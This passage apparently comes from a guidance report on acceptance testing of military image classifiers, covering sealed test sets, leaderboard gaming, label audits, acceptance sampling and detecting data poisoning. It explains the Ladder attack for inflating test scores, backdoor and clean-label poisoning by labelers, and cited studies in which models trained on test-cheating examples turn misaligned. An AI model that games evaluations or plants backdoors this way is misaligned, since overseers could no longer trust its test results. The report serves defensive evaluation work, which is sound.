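NIST is now trying to extend sealed testing to many other fields. In July, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). The *AITE Overview* lists tests on controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials), reviewing human genetic variants (10,000 trials), and recognizing public safety events in images (3,000 trials). Outside organizations can supply a private dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well models perform the task. NIST hopes to build hundreds of tests but will accept very few in the first of four phases.

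The vehicle office could offer an unclassified version of its test to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* and learn what competing models can do before it writes a requirement. But AITE would not replace the office's own acceptance test. Participation is voluntary, and NIST publishes the results. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, which rules out secret imagery. It also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, so a good score on public safety images is little evidence that a model can recognize missile launchers.

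In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, the software and computing environment that loads a model, runs tests and scores the answers. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, the project is called MYSTIC DEPOT and would serve many programs. The agencies wanted a harness that could assess any vendor's system, even on computers with no outside connection. They also wanted hard-to-game, government-specific benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. Companies had less than two weeks to respond. As of early December 2026, no award appears to have been publicly announced, so an office buying a model soon should plan to run its own harness.

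### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

Suppose the vehicle classifier fails, the contractor changes it and the office tests it again. The contractor has used the first score to choose the second model. Hardt (2017) explains in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that repeated feedback makes a model depend on the test data, which invalidates the usual confidence bounds. This can happen without dishonesty, as with delivering the luckiest of fifty versions.

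*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the danger of returning a score for every submission with an attack that involves no learning. On a test where each image is either "military" or "civilian", the attacker submits k sets of random answers and sees the score of each. Some score slightly above 50% by luck, and the attacker keeps those. For each image, the attacker then takes a majority vote among the sets kept, which combines their small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows as √(k/n), where n is the number of test images, yet the attacker still can't classify images outside the test any better than chance.

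By a rough calculation, the attack inflates the score by about 0.22 × √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test images. With 500 submissions and 5,000 images, this is seven percentage points. Submitting the luckiest of the 500 sets would gain only about two points, because the gain from picking the best set grows much more slowly with k, roughly as √(log k / n). The attack gains more because it combines information from many scores.

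Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated test with 4,000 scored labels. As the number of submissions grew, the reported score became badly misleading, while accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed near 50%. Hiding the images doesn't prevent the attack, because a contractor could submit models that compute a random-looking answer from each image's pixels, then build a final model that takes the majority vote of those that happened to score above 50%.

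Their remedy, called the Ladder, announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is half a point and the best announced score is 95%. If the next version scores 95.3%, the contractor sees 95% again. If it scores 95.7%, the contractor sees 95.5%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest half point. The attacker can no longer tell which submissions were slightly lucky. For k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error is proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The office should keep the exact scores, because the Ladder also hides when a new version is worse than the last.

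*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that can cause severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder handles many submissions well but may be vulnerable to many accounts. The prime contractor and its subcontractors should therefore share one account and one submission limit.

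*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another approach, the reusable holdout. An algorithm compares a model's score on the sealed set with its score on the training data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, the contractor gets back the training score, which it already knew. If they differ by more, it gets the sealed score with random noise added, and this uses one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so that the contractor can't work out the sealed score by finding where the answers switch from one kind to the other.

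Image classifiers often score close to 100% on their own training data, so using that score as the first estimate would quickly exhaust the budget. The office could instead use the contractor's score on its validation data, since the proof allows the first estimate to come from any source. An honest contractor that predicts 95% accuracy, and whose model achieves it, would usually learn only that the office agrees.

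Neither method offers a useful guarantee for 5,000 images. With 20 submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the error is below about 18 percentage points. With the same submissions and confidence, a tolerance of one point, and the smallest possible budget, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about 113 million images. These are worst-case bounds, and the Ladder's error stayed small in the simulated attack, but an office can't cite either proof to show that its own score is accurate.

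### The evidence from real competitions

Overfitting through repeated scoring has often been small in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model. Competitors received repeated scores on one set of data, and a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

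Blum and Hardt examined one Kaggle contest, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against 3,600 scored examples. If √(k/n) described how much ordinary competitors overfit, the public scores should have been far too high. Instead, the top 50 submissions had public scores slightly worse than their final scores, by an amount that chance could explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes this mild partly because someone who only checks whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule.

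Recht and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Each percentage point that models gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If ten years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

The competition results may understate the risk of gaming in a defense contract. Kaggle competitors know that a second hidden set will decide the winner, so they gain little by gaming the public score. A contractor whose payment depends on one test set has more to gain. Still, even a dishonest contractor can learn very little about the test set from three or four attempts. Unrepresentative test images are the bigger danger, and an office should spend most of its money preventing them.

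### Rationing scores and replacing images

The simplest protection is to limit submissions. Cutting 500 attempts to five reduces the worst-case inflation of the score by a factor of ten, because the inflation grows with the square root of the number of attempts. The contractor loses little if it has practice images for finding software errors.

Rounding scores to whole percentages is not enough to stop a determined contractor that has hundreds of attempts. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the rounding step is as large as 1/√n, which is 1.4 percentage points for 5,000 images. When they wrote, Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which gave almost no protection.

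Reporting only "pass" or "fail" is much safer, especially if testing ends at the first pass. Before its sixth attempt, the contractor knows only that its first five failed, so it could have planned all six models in advance. A model with a true accuracy of 92% has less than one chance in ten million of scoring 94% on 5,000 independent images, so the chance that any of six such models passes is less than six in ten million. If the images come in groups of 20, as in the earlier example, the chance is still only roughly one in 1,000 per attempt.

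More detailed replies weaken this protection quickly. Dwork and colleagues prove that replies totaling k bits can multiply the chance of a misleading result by up to 2^k. If the office reports a separate pass or fail for each of four conditions, five replies total 20 bits and can multiply that chance by up to about one million. The contractor needs to know roughly what went wrong, but the office can explain this using other images.

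Fresh images give the strongest protection and cost the most. The office could instead use 1,825 of its 5,000 images for interim tests and keep the other 3,175 sealed until the acceptance test, where they would give a margin of error of about 0.8 points. TrojAI's evaluators made a similar split for the image-classification round of December 2020, building 288 AI models for testing and another 288 as a holdout set, in addition to 1,008 for training. Drawing a new random selection from the same pool for each test is cheaper, but the selections overlap, so the contractor gradually learns about the whole pool.

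New images may also be easier or harder than the old ones. The office should keep a copy of the previous model and run it on the new images alongside its replacement. If the previous model scored 95% on the old images and both models score 91% on the new ones, the new images are probably harder and the new model is about as good as the previous one.

After a failure, the contractor will want to see the vehicles its model got wrong. The office can show the contractor some of the interim images but must then retire them. Lincoln Laboratory advises that test data no longer counts as unseen once a developer has received it, even if the evaluator trusts the developer not to train on it.

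## Relabeling a sample of the training data

A model can pass a sealed test even if thousands of its training labels are wrong, so an office that has the training data should also have independent people relabel a sample of it. The Department of Defense tells testers in its 2025 guidebook to ask whether data are correctly labeled. But at the time, the department had no official guidance on how to comply with its rules for verifying training data, so an office has to design the audit itself.

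### From a frozen file list to an error count

The office uses a random number generator to draw the sample from the list of hashes that the contractor handed over before learning which images the office would pick. If the office can relabel 2,000 images, the simplest choice is to draw 100 from each of the 20 batches. The office should record the generator's starting number so that the contractor can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody deliberately picked bad images.

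The sample should also cover as many photographs as possible, since images cut from the same photograph tend to share errors. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends sampling whole images rather than the boxes that labelers draw inside them.

As with the sealed test set, two people label each image without seeing each other's answers, and an expert settles disagreements. The two relabelers use the same written instructions as the contractor's labelers, because otherwise the audit would partly measure the difference between the instructions. They also don't see the contractor's label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator saw each image with its existing label and judged the label correct, wrong or unclear. On control images with known answers, the annotator never rejected a correct label but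 accepted 29% of the wrong ones. One person's results can't show how much of this came from seeing the label first, but hiding the label takes no extra work.

The expert, ideally a senior imagery analyst, should also check the images where the two relabelers agree with each other but not with the contractor, because each one may count against the contractor. If 2% of the labels are wrong, this adds only about 40 images. The analyst sees the competing labels in random order, without knowing who chose which.

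The relabelers also make mistakes. To measure them, the office mixes in control images whose true labels it knows, then corrects the result:

true error rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of correct labels that the audit counts as wrong, and m is the share of wrong labels that it misses. If the audit finds errors in 3% of labels, with f at 1% and m at 10%, the corrected error rate is about 2.2%. When errors are rare, f matters more than m, because almost all of the labels are correct and any of them could be wrongly flagged. Measuring f is also hard. Even if the audit flags none of 300 correctly labeled controls, that shows only that f is probably below 1%.

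Finally, the office counts the errors by labeler, batch and class. Suppose 50 people labeled the images, the sample includes 40 from each, and 2% of all labels are wrong. Five errors in 40 suggests that a labeler was careless or even dishonest, but if all 50 people were equally careful, there would still be about a 6% chance that at least one of them made five or more errors. The office should relabel more of that person's images before accusing anyone.

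A random sample may also contain few examples of a rare class. If 1% of the images show missile launchers, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20. The office could add images that the contractor labeled "launcher", but it would still miss launchers labeled "civilian truck", the errors the office fears most.

### When the relabelers disagree

Simple agreement can make a labeling task look easier than it is. Suppose two people sort images into "military" and "civilian", and each calls 10% of them military. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 82% of the images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

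kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 94% of the images, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each person had called half the images military, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 94% would give a kappa of 0.88. The office therefore shouldn't compare kappas between batches with very different mixes of vehicles.

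The office should compute kappa from the relabelers' answers before the analyst resolves any disagreements, and should compute it separately for classes that look alike. A low kappa for flatbed trucks and missile transporters means that the instructions or the images are too poor for anyone to label those vehicles reliably. A high kappa is less informative because, as Klie and colleagues warn, agreement does not guarantee correctness. Two people who learned from the same faulty recognition guide will make the same mistakes.

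When experts disagree, the office first has to find out why. If the instructions don't say whether an empty transporter counts as a launcher, the office should fix the definition, and it can't fairly blame the contractor for guessing. If the image is too blurry, a clearer image of the same place may resolve the disagreement. Otherwise, the right label is "unclear", because a majority vote would hide the uncertainty.

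The office can then report the error rate as a range, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* does, by counting every unclear label first as correct and then as wrong. If 40 of 2,000 labels are wrong and 60 are unclear, the error rate is between 2% and 5%. If the contract allows 3%, whether the data passes depends on how the office counts unclear labels, so it should decide this in advance. The fairest rule is probably to count only definite errors against the contractor. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also counted only definite errors when an expert checked 200 randomly chosen labels per dataset for wrong classes.

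That rule tends to understate the error rate. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) rechecked 1,047 test questions about medical calculations and found 286 likely errors, or 27.3%. The AI agents that recomputed the answers could not reach a large enough majority on another 160 hard questions. The true error rate could be substantially higher if many of those are wrong too.

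### Deciding whether a batch passes

An acceptance plan is a rule fixed in advance: inspect n items and accept the batch if at most c are wrong. Suppose the office inspects 300 images from a batch of 10,000 and accepts the batch if it finds six errors or fewer. If p is the batch's true error rate, the chance of finding exactly k errors is approximately:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the results for k = 0 to 6 gives the chance that the batch passes. Klie and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the exact chance because it accounts for each item being inspected at most once. The result differs noticeably for small batches, but very little for 300 images out of 10,000.

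A batch with 1% errors passes about 97% of the time. The chance of passing falls to 61% at 2% errors, 20% at 3%, a little over 4% at 4%, and less than 1% at 5%. Statisticians call the plot of this chance against the error rate the operating characteristic curve. It starts at 100%, stays nearly flat up to 1% errors and then drops steeply. A plan that passed every batch below the limit and none above it would require inspecting every image.

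| Images inspected (n) | Errors allowed (c) | Passes with 1% errors | Passes with 2% errors | Passes with 4% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 92% | 68% | 23% |
| 300 | 3 | 65% | 15% | Under 1% |
| 300 | 6 | 97% | 61% | 4% |
| 600 | 12 | 99% | 58% | Under 1% |

Lowering c moves the curve to the left, so both bad and good batches fail more often. If the office allowed three errors in 300 instead of six, it would reject about a third of the batches that are 99% correct. Raising n and c together makes the curve steeper, which is what the office wants, but each extra image costs money to relabel.

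Inspecting 300 images in each of 20 batches would take 6,000 relabeled images, three times the budget. The budget would cover 100 per batch, but almost a quarter of batches with 4% errors would then pass. It may be better to judge each subcontractor's delivery as a whole, inspecting 600 images from each and allowing up to 12 errors, which takes 1,800 images in total. But good batches can hide a bad one. If a subcontractor delivers about 67,000 images, and one batch of 10,000 has 10% errors while the rest have 1%, the delivery still passes about one time in three. The office should also look at the error count for each batch. About 90 of the 600 images would come from the bad batch, and about nine of those would have errors, which would be hard to overlook.

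The office can also save money by stopping early. In sequential sampling, the relabelers work through a batch in random order, and after each image the office decides whether to accept, reject or continue. Under a plan roughly as strict as checking 300 images and allowing six errors, the office could accept after 97 images without an error, and each error would add about 46 images to the inspection. It could reject after three errors in the first 25 images. By a rough calculation, a batch with 1% errors would need about 170 images on average.

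Klie and colleagues simulated such plans on two language datasets with known errors. Their stricter plans aimed to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. In CoNLL 2003, news text in which annotators marked names, 6.4% of the sentences had errors. Sequential sampling needed an average of 92 sentences to reach a decision, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample, and almost all the simulated inspections correctly ended in rejection. In a set of IMDB film reviews, about 2% of the labels were wrong. That rate is between the two limits, so the decisions were inconclusive. Sequential sampling also saved less work, needing an average of 462 reviews instead of 682. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the size of the fixed sample, because inspection of a borderline batch could otherwise continue indefinitely.

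### The military sampling standards

The US military originally used acceptance sampling to check equipment on delivery. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (MIL-STD-105E, 1989) also covers "data or records", so it can reasonably be applied to training labels. Under the standard, each batch should consist of items made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time. Mixing two subcontractors' work in one batch would break this rule and make any errors harder to trace.

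The department designed the standard mainly for a long series of batches. If two out of five consecutive batches fail, inspection becomes stricter and stays that way until five in a row pass. A subcontractor in the vehicle example delivers only six or seven batches, so these rules would have little time to take effect. For isolated batches, the department advises choosing a plan by the error rate at which a batch would pass only 5% or 10% of the time. With a sample of 300 images and six allowed errors, a batch with an error rate of just under 4% would pass 5% of the time.

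The Department of Defense canceled MIL-STD-105E in February 1995 and referred buyers to civilian standards, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995). Quality Magazine reports that a 2008 notice recommends either a civilian standard or the department's *DoD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996), which encourages suppliers to prevent defects instead of relying on inspectors to find them. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), was published in January 2026 and also covers records.

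In a 1995 standard on writing specifications, the Department of Defense prohibited fixed defect levels as firm requirements because they imply that some defects are allowable. A contracting office can avoid this problem by requiring correct labels in the specification and putting n and c in the acceptance terms. The contract should also require the contractor to fix every error the audit finds, even in a batch that passes.

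### Searching for labels that a model doubts

A random sample of 2,000 leaves 198,000 images unchecked. To find more of the wrong labels, the office can have a model flag suspicious ones for people to inspect. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so the office can use almost any classifier.

For the vehicle data, the office could use cross-validation. It would split the images into five parts, train a model on four and run it on the fifth, then repeat this, holding out a different part each time, until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. This matters because a model that trained on a wrong label may have memorized it.

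The office next computes a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class across images labeled with it. An image is suspect if the model's probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the office uses the most probable one. For example, if images labeled "launcher" get an average launcher probability of 0.70, an image labeled "truck" with a launcher probability of 0.75 is probably a mislabeled launcher. A single cutoff of 0.9 for all classes would miss it, because the model's probabilities are lower for launchers than for common vehicles.

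Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet were labeled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the label is correct but too general. The vehicle dataset would have a similar problem if one subcontractor labeled launchers "military truck" while the others named the exact type.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) applied Northcutt's method to ten test sets that researchers use to measure progress, and people checked the labels it flagged. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that test sets derived from ImageNet had 1.7 to 5.8 times the error rate of ImageNet itself. Since famous datasets have error rates like these, an office should expect a few percent of an honest contractor's labels to be wrong.

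Language models can help find labeling errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* found that a model alone did better than crowd workers who lacked substantial training or expertise, and that people working with a model did better still. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used language models to choose items for people to relabel in two logic datasets, and reports that the models rarely flagged correct items. It advises confirming this on a small set of items with known answers before using the method on new data. This check is especially important for military imagery, which may look very different from a commercial model's training images.

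Confident learning is less suited to finding sabotage. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so that all launchers are equally likely to be mislabeled as trucks. An attacker who relabels only the launchers with a certain roof pattern violates this assumption. The checking models may also learn the backdoor. If the 100 poisoned images are spread evenly over the five parts, each model trains on about 80 of them. It may then confidently predict the attacker's label for the other 20, and the method will not flag them. The office can reduce this risk by dividing the data by subcontractor, so that a model trained on two companies' labels checks the third's. This should work better if only one company has a dishonest labeler.

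### Why the office still needs a random sample

Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of 2%. A random sample of 1,000 would find only about 20 errors, but it would let the office estimate the rate at about 2%, with a margin of 0.9 percentage points. If the office instead inspects the 1,000 most suspicious images and finds 600 errors, it can't work out the dataset's error rate from that result. The 60% rate among the inspected images is too high because the office chose images that were likely to be wrong, and dividing 600 by 200,000 gives 0.3%, which is too low because it assumes every other label is correct.

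The bias can be large. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that 47% of the labels are wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. Many images seem hard only because their labels are wrong. Klie and colleagues therefore prefer random sampling for estimating an error rate, even though automatic searches find more errors per hour of work.

The office can get some of the benefits of both by sampling at random within each group. Suppose the model flags 5,000 images. The relabelers check 500 of these, chosen at random, and find 300 errors, which suggests 3,000 errors in the flagged group. They also check 1,500 of the other 195,000 images and find eight errors, which suggests another 1,040. The estimated total is 4,040, or 2.0% of the dataset. The margin of error is about 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for a simple random sample of 2,000, and the office finds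 308 wrong labels instead of about 40. This works only if the office also samples the unflagged images, which contain about a quarter of the estimated errors.

### What relabeling cannot see

All of these methods detect only wrong labels, so they would miss clean-label poisoning even if the office relabeled all 200,000 images perfectly. Relabelers could also report anything odd in a picture, but they would notice only visible alterations.

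If the government supplied the original imagery, the office can compare the contractor's images with its own copies. The comparison has to allow for differences caused by cropping and compression, but an unexplained patch of changed pixels would be strong evidence of tampering. The comparison would not catch an attacker who chose unaltered photographs that shared an unusual feature.

Audits of text may also miss harm that does not lie in any single item. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass an automated screen and still make a small model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

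The same training examples can be nearly harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small language model on examples of cheating on programming tests, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers roughly 7% of the time, about as often as before. When they mixed in clean examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% on prompts that included the instruction but did not change on ordinary prompts.

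They suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every training example contains the instruction, the data doesn't link it to bad behavior in particular. When clean examples lack both the instruction and the bad behavior, the model can learn that the two go together, and the instruction becomes a trigger. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect in a handwritten-digit classifier trained with some wrong labels, so the problem is not limited to text.

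An office that tests one subcontractor's data separately might find it harmless, even though it would create a backdoor when the prime contractor combined it with clean data from the other two subcontractors. The office should therefore ask for the complete training set, mixed in the proportions the contractor used. If it trains a small model to check the data's effects, it should use that mixture rather than each subcontractor's share.

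## The odds that a sample catches rare poisoning

An acceptance plan for ordinary label errors can allow a few mistakes because it is meant to estimate how common they are. But a hundred poisoned images might be enough to plant a backdoor, even though they would hardly change the error rate of a 200,000-image dataset. To check for poisoning, the office therefore needs to know how likely its sample is to contain at least one poisoned image.

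### Drawing at least one poisoned image

Suppose a dataset has N images, m of which are poisoned, and the office inspects n of them without picking any image twice. Consider the poisoned images one at a time. The first lies outside the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − 1 images remain, of which N − n − 1 are outside the sample, so the second poisoned image is also outside with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing in this way gives m fractions, and their product is the exact chance of missing every poisoned image:

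chance of missing all = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

If m is small, each fraction is close to 1 − f, where f = n/N is the share of the dataset that the office inspects. This gives a much simpler formula:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^m

If inspectors check 2,000 of 200,000 images, f is 1%. If 100 of the 200,000 images are poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The exact formula gives the same answer to within about 0.01 percentage points. The sample contains one poisoned image on average, but 37% of such samples contain none.

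To reach 95%, the office would have to inspect about 5,900 images, almost three times its budget. That is 2.95% of the dataset, from 1 − 0.05^(1/100). The required sample is roughly 3N/m, which gives 6,000 here.

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when they check whether a few items are missing from a large store. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, starts from the same approximation and uses methods consistent with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, the IAEA measures an inspection plan by its chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. The program office can choose m in a similar way, by estimating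 the smallest number of poisoned images that could plausibly plant a working backdoor. It doesn't need to guess how many poisoned images exist.

Sampling tables from other fields can be misleading here. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* calculates that 99 items are enough for a 95% chance of finding a defect if 3% of the items are defective. The sample size is the same for 15,000 items as for 10 million, because the number of defects grows in proportion to the inventory. But an attacker who needs only 100 poisoned images does not have to add more when the dataset grows. If the vehicle dataset had two million images instead of 200,000, the office would have to inspect about 59,000 for a 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one.

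### When inspectors overlook a poisoned image

An inspector may look straight at a poisoned image and see nothing wrong. If s is the chance of recognizing a poisoned image once it is in the sample, the audit catches each one with probability f × s, and the formula becomes:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − fs)^m

If s is 0.2, the office's chance of catching at least one of the 100 poisoned images falls from 63% to 18%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 29,500 inspections.

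| Poisoned images | Chance of detection, s = 1 | Sample for 95%, s = 1 | Chance of detection, s = 0.2 | Sample for 95%, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 51,800 | 2% | Impossible |
| 100 | 63% | 5,900 | 18% | 29,500 |
| 250 | 92% | 2,400 | 39% | 11,900 |
| 750 | Over 99% | 800 | 78% | 4,000 |

The table shows the chances of detection for a sample of 2,000 images. With ten poisoned images and s at 0.2, even inspecting all 200,000 images would give only an 89% chance of detection.

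s depends on the type of poisoning. If a dishonest labeler marked a clearly visible missile launcher "civilian truck", the relabelers would probably disagree, so s would be close to 1. In clean-label poisoning the label is correct, so the inspector has to notice something odd about the picture.

Experiments with people have given very different results. In *WaNet* (2021), 40 people who had learned how the attack worked judged whether images of traffic signs were genuine. They missed 38.6% of the altered images, which puts s at about 0.61. But half the images were genuine and the overall error rate was 28%, so they must also have wrongly flagged about 17% of the genuine ones. At that rate, inspectors would wrongly flag nearly 350 genuine images in a sample of 2,000. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 briefed participants picked the poisoned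 image out of five no more often than they would have by guessing.

The formula also assumes that inspectors have a separate chance of noticing each poisoned image. If all 100 images carry the same trigger, an inspector who can't see it in one probably can't see it in the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the inspectors can recognize the trigger, and that if they can, they always do. The chance of detection is then 0.2 × 63%, or 13%, and no sample can raise it above 20%. The office would gain more from examining images better, such as by comparing them with the government's original copies, than from taking a larger sample. Nuclear inspectors use a similar remedy. Because a measuring instrument misses losses smaller than its usual error, Lu and colleagues propose measuring a smaller sample with a more precise instrument.

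### One poisoned image among twenty mistakes

An inspector who finds a launcher labeled "civilian truck" can't tell from the label alone whether someone planted it or made an honest mistake. If honest labelers get 1% of the labels wrong, the 2,000 inspected images will contain about 20 honest mistakes and, on average, one poisoned image. The inspector can't detect the attack from the total number of errors either, because the number of honest mistakes alone could easily be anywhere from 12 to 29.

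Two launchers with the same odd pattern on the roof and the same wrong label would look more suspicious than one, but the chance of drawing at least two of the 100 poisoned images is 26%. Raising it to 95% would take about 9,300 inspections.

A cheaper approach is to follow up on military vehicles mislabeled as civilian. The office could inspect 1,200 images at first and keep the other 800 inspections in reserve. For each such error, it would use the labeling record to draw another 200 images labeled by the same person. Suppose 50 people each labeled 4,000 images, and one of them planted all 100 poisoned images. The extra 200 images from that person would contain about five more poisoned ones, with a 96% chance of at least two.

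The first 1,200 images have a 45% chance of including a poisoned one, compared with 63% for the full 2,000. But the office would then have about a 43% chance of seeing a repeated pattern, instead of 26%. This works if one person is responsible and the first stage produces no more than four leads. An attacker who controlled several labelers' accounts could spread the poisoned images among them.

### Random and directed samples

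When all the poison is in one batch, drawing 100 images from each of the 20 batches is barely more likely to catch it than a simple random sample is. The poisoned batch contains 100 poisoned images among 10,000, so the chance of drawing at least one is 63.6%, compared with 63.4% for a simple random sample. The poison is more concentrated in that batch, but the office inspects only 100 images there.

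The office can do far better if it has good reason to suspect the right batch. A sample of 2,000 of that batch's 10,000 images would almost certainly include a poisoned one, and even with s at 0.2, the chance of detection would be 98%. But if the office chose a single batch at random, it would pick the poisoned one only 5% of the time.

A compromise usually makes more sense than inspecting only the suspected batch. Suppose the office inspects 300 images from that batch and divides the other 1,700 among the remaining 19. If its suspicion is right, the chance of drawing a poisoned image rises from 63% under an even spread to 95%. If the poison is in another batch, the chance falls only to 59%. The compromise is better than an even spread if the office thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the suspected batch is the poisoned one. Modest evidence could justify that belief, such as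 signs that a subcontractor hired new labelers shortly before the batch or can't explain a gap in its records.

The office can also direct its sample by label. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned images normally carry the label the attacker wants the model to give. An adversary hiding missile launchers would probably choose a harmless label such as "civilian truck". If 20,000 images have that label, they would include all 100 poisoned images, and a sample of 2,000 would again be practically certain to contain at least one. With s at 0.2, the chance of detection would be 87%, compared with 18% for a sample of the whole dataset. This may be the best use of a small budget when the office has no particular batch in mind. But the attacker could choose "bus" or "farm vehicle" instead, so the office should divide the sample among several labels an adversary might find useful.

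The office still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

### Why the draw must be secret and random

These probabilities assume that the attacker cannot predict which images the office will inspect. If the office always checks the first 100 files in each batch, a dishonest labeler can put the poisoned images after file 100. The formula would still give a 63% chance of detection, but the real chance would be zero. Picking images by eye is also risky, because people tend to choose clear or unusual pictures and an attacker can learn to poison other ones.

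Once the office has the contractor's hashes, it should choose the random generator's starting number unpredictably, for example by rolling dice in front of both parties. If the contractor could guess the number, as it easily might if the office used the delivery date, it could work out the whole sample in advance. Los Alamos National Laboratory takes a similar precaution with nuclear material. As Wendelberger describes, it locks the affected inventory records before a count so that nobody can enter transactions, and a sampling program lists the items to verify.

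The program office can publish its sampling rule as long as it keeps the draw secret. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) analyzes contests between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may try to cheat, and shows that in some situations it is natural for the inspector to announce a strategy and commit to it. The office could announce that it will inspect at least 0.8% of every batch, chosen at random, and will inspect some batches more heavily. A labeler would then know that poisoned examples in any batch could be caught. If the office instead sampled only work by new subcontractors, an attacker would have a good reason to recruit someone at an old one.

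Each audit also needs a new random sample. If the contractor uses the same poisoned dataset for three deliveries, three independent samples of 2,000 images give a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image, compared with 63% if auditors inspect the same 2,000 images each time.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The least certain number in these calculations is m. The largest experiments on it used language models and suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

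Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. Dilution did not protect the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

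They found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. This attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

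The 250-document figure is not a safety threshold, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, and other backdoors may need fewer or more. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading models, and they planted only simple behaviors. They also left open whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a simplified test, further training on examples of correct behavior almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor from one model.

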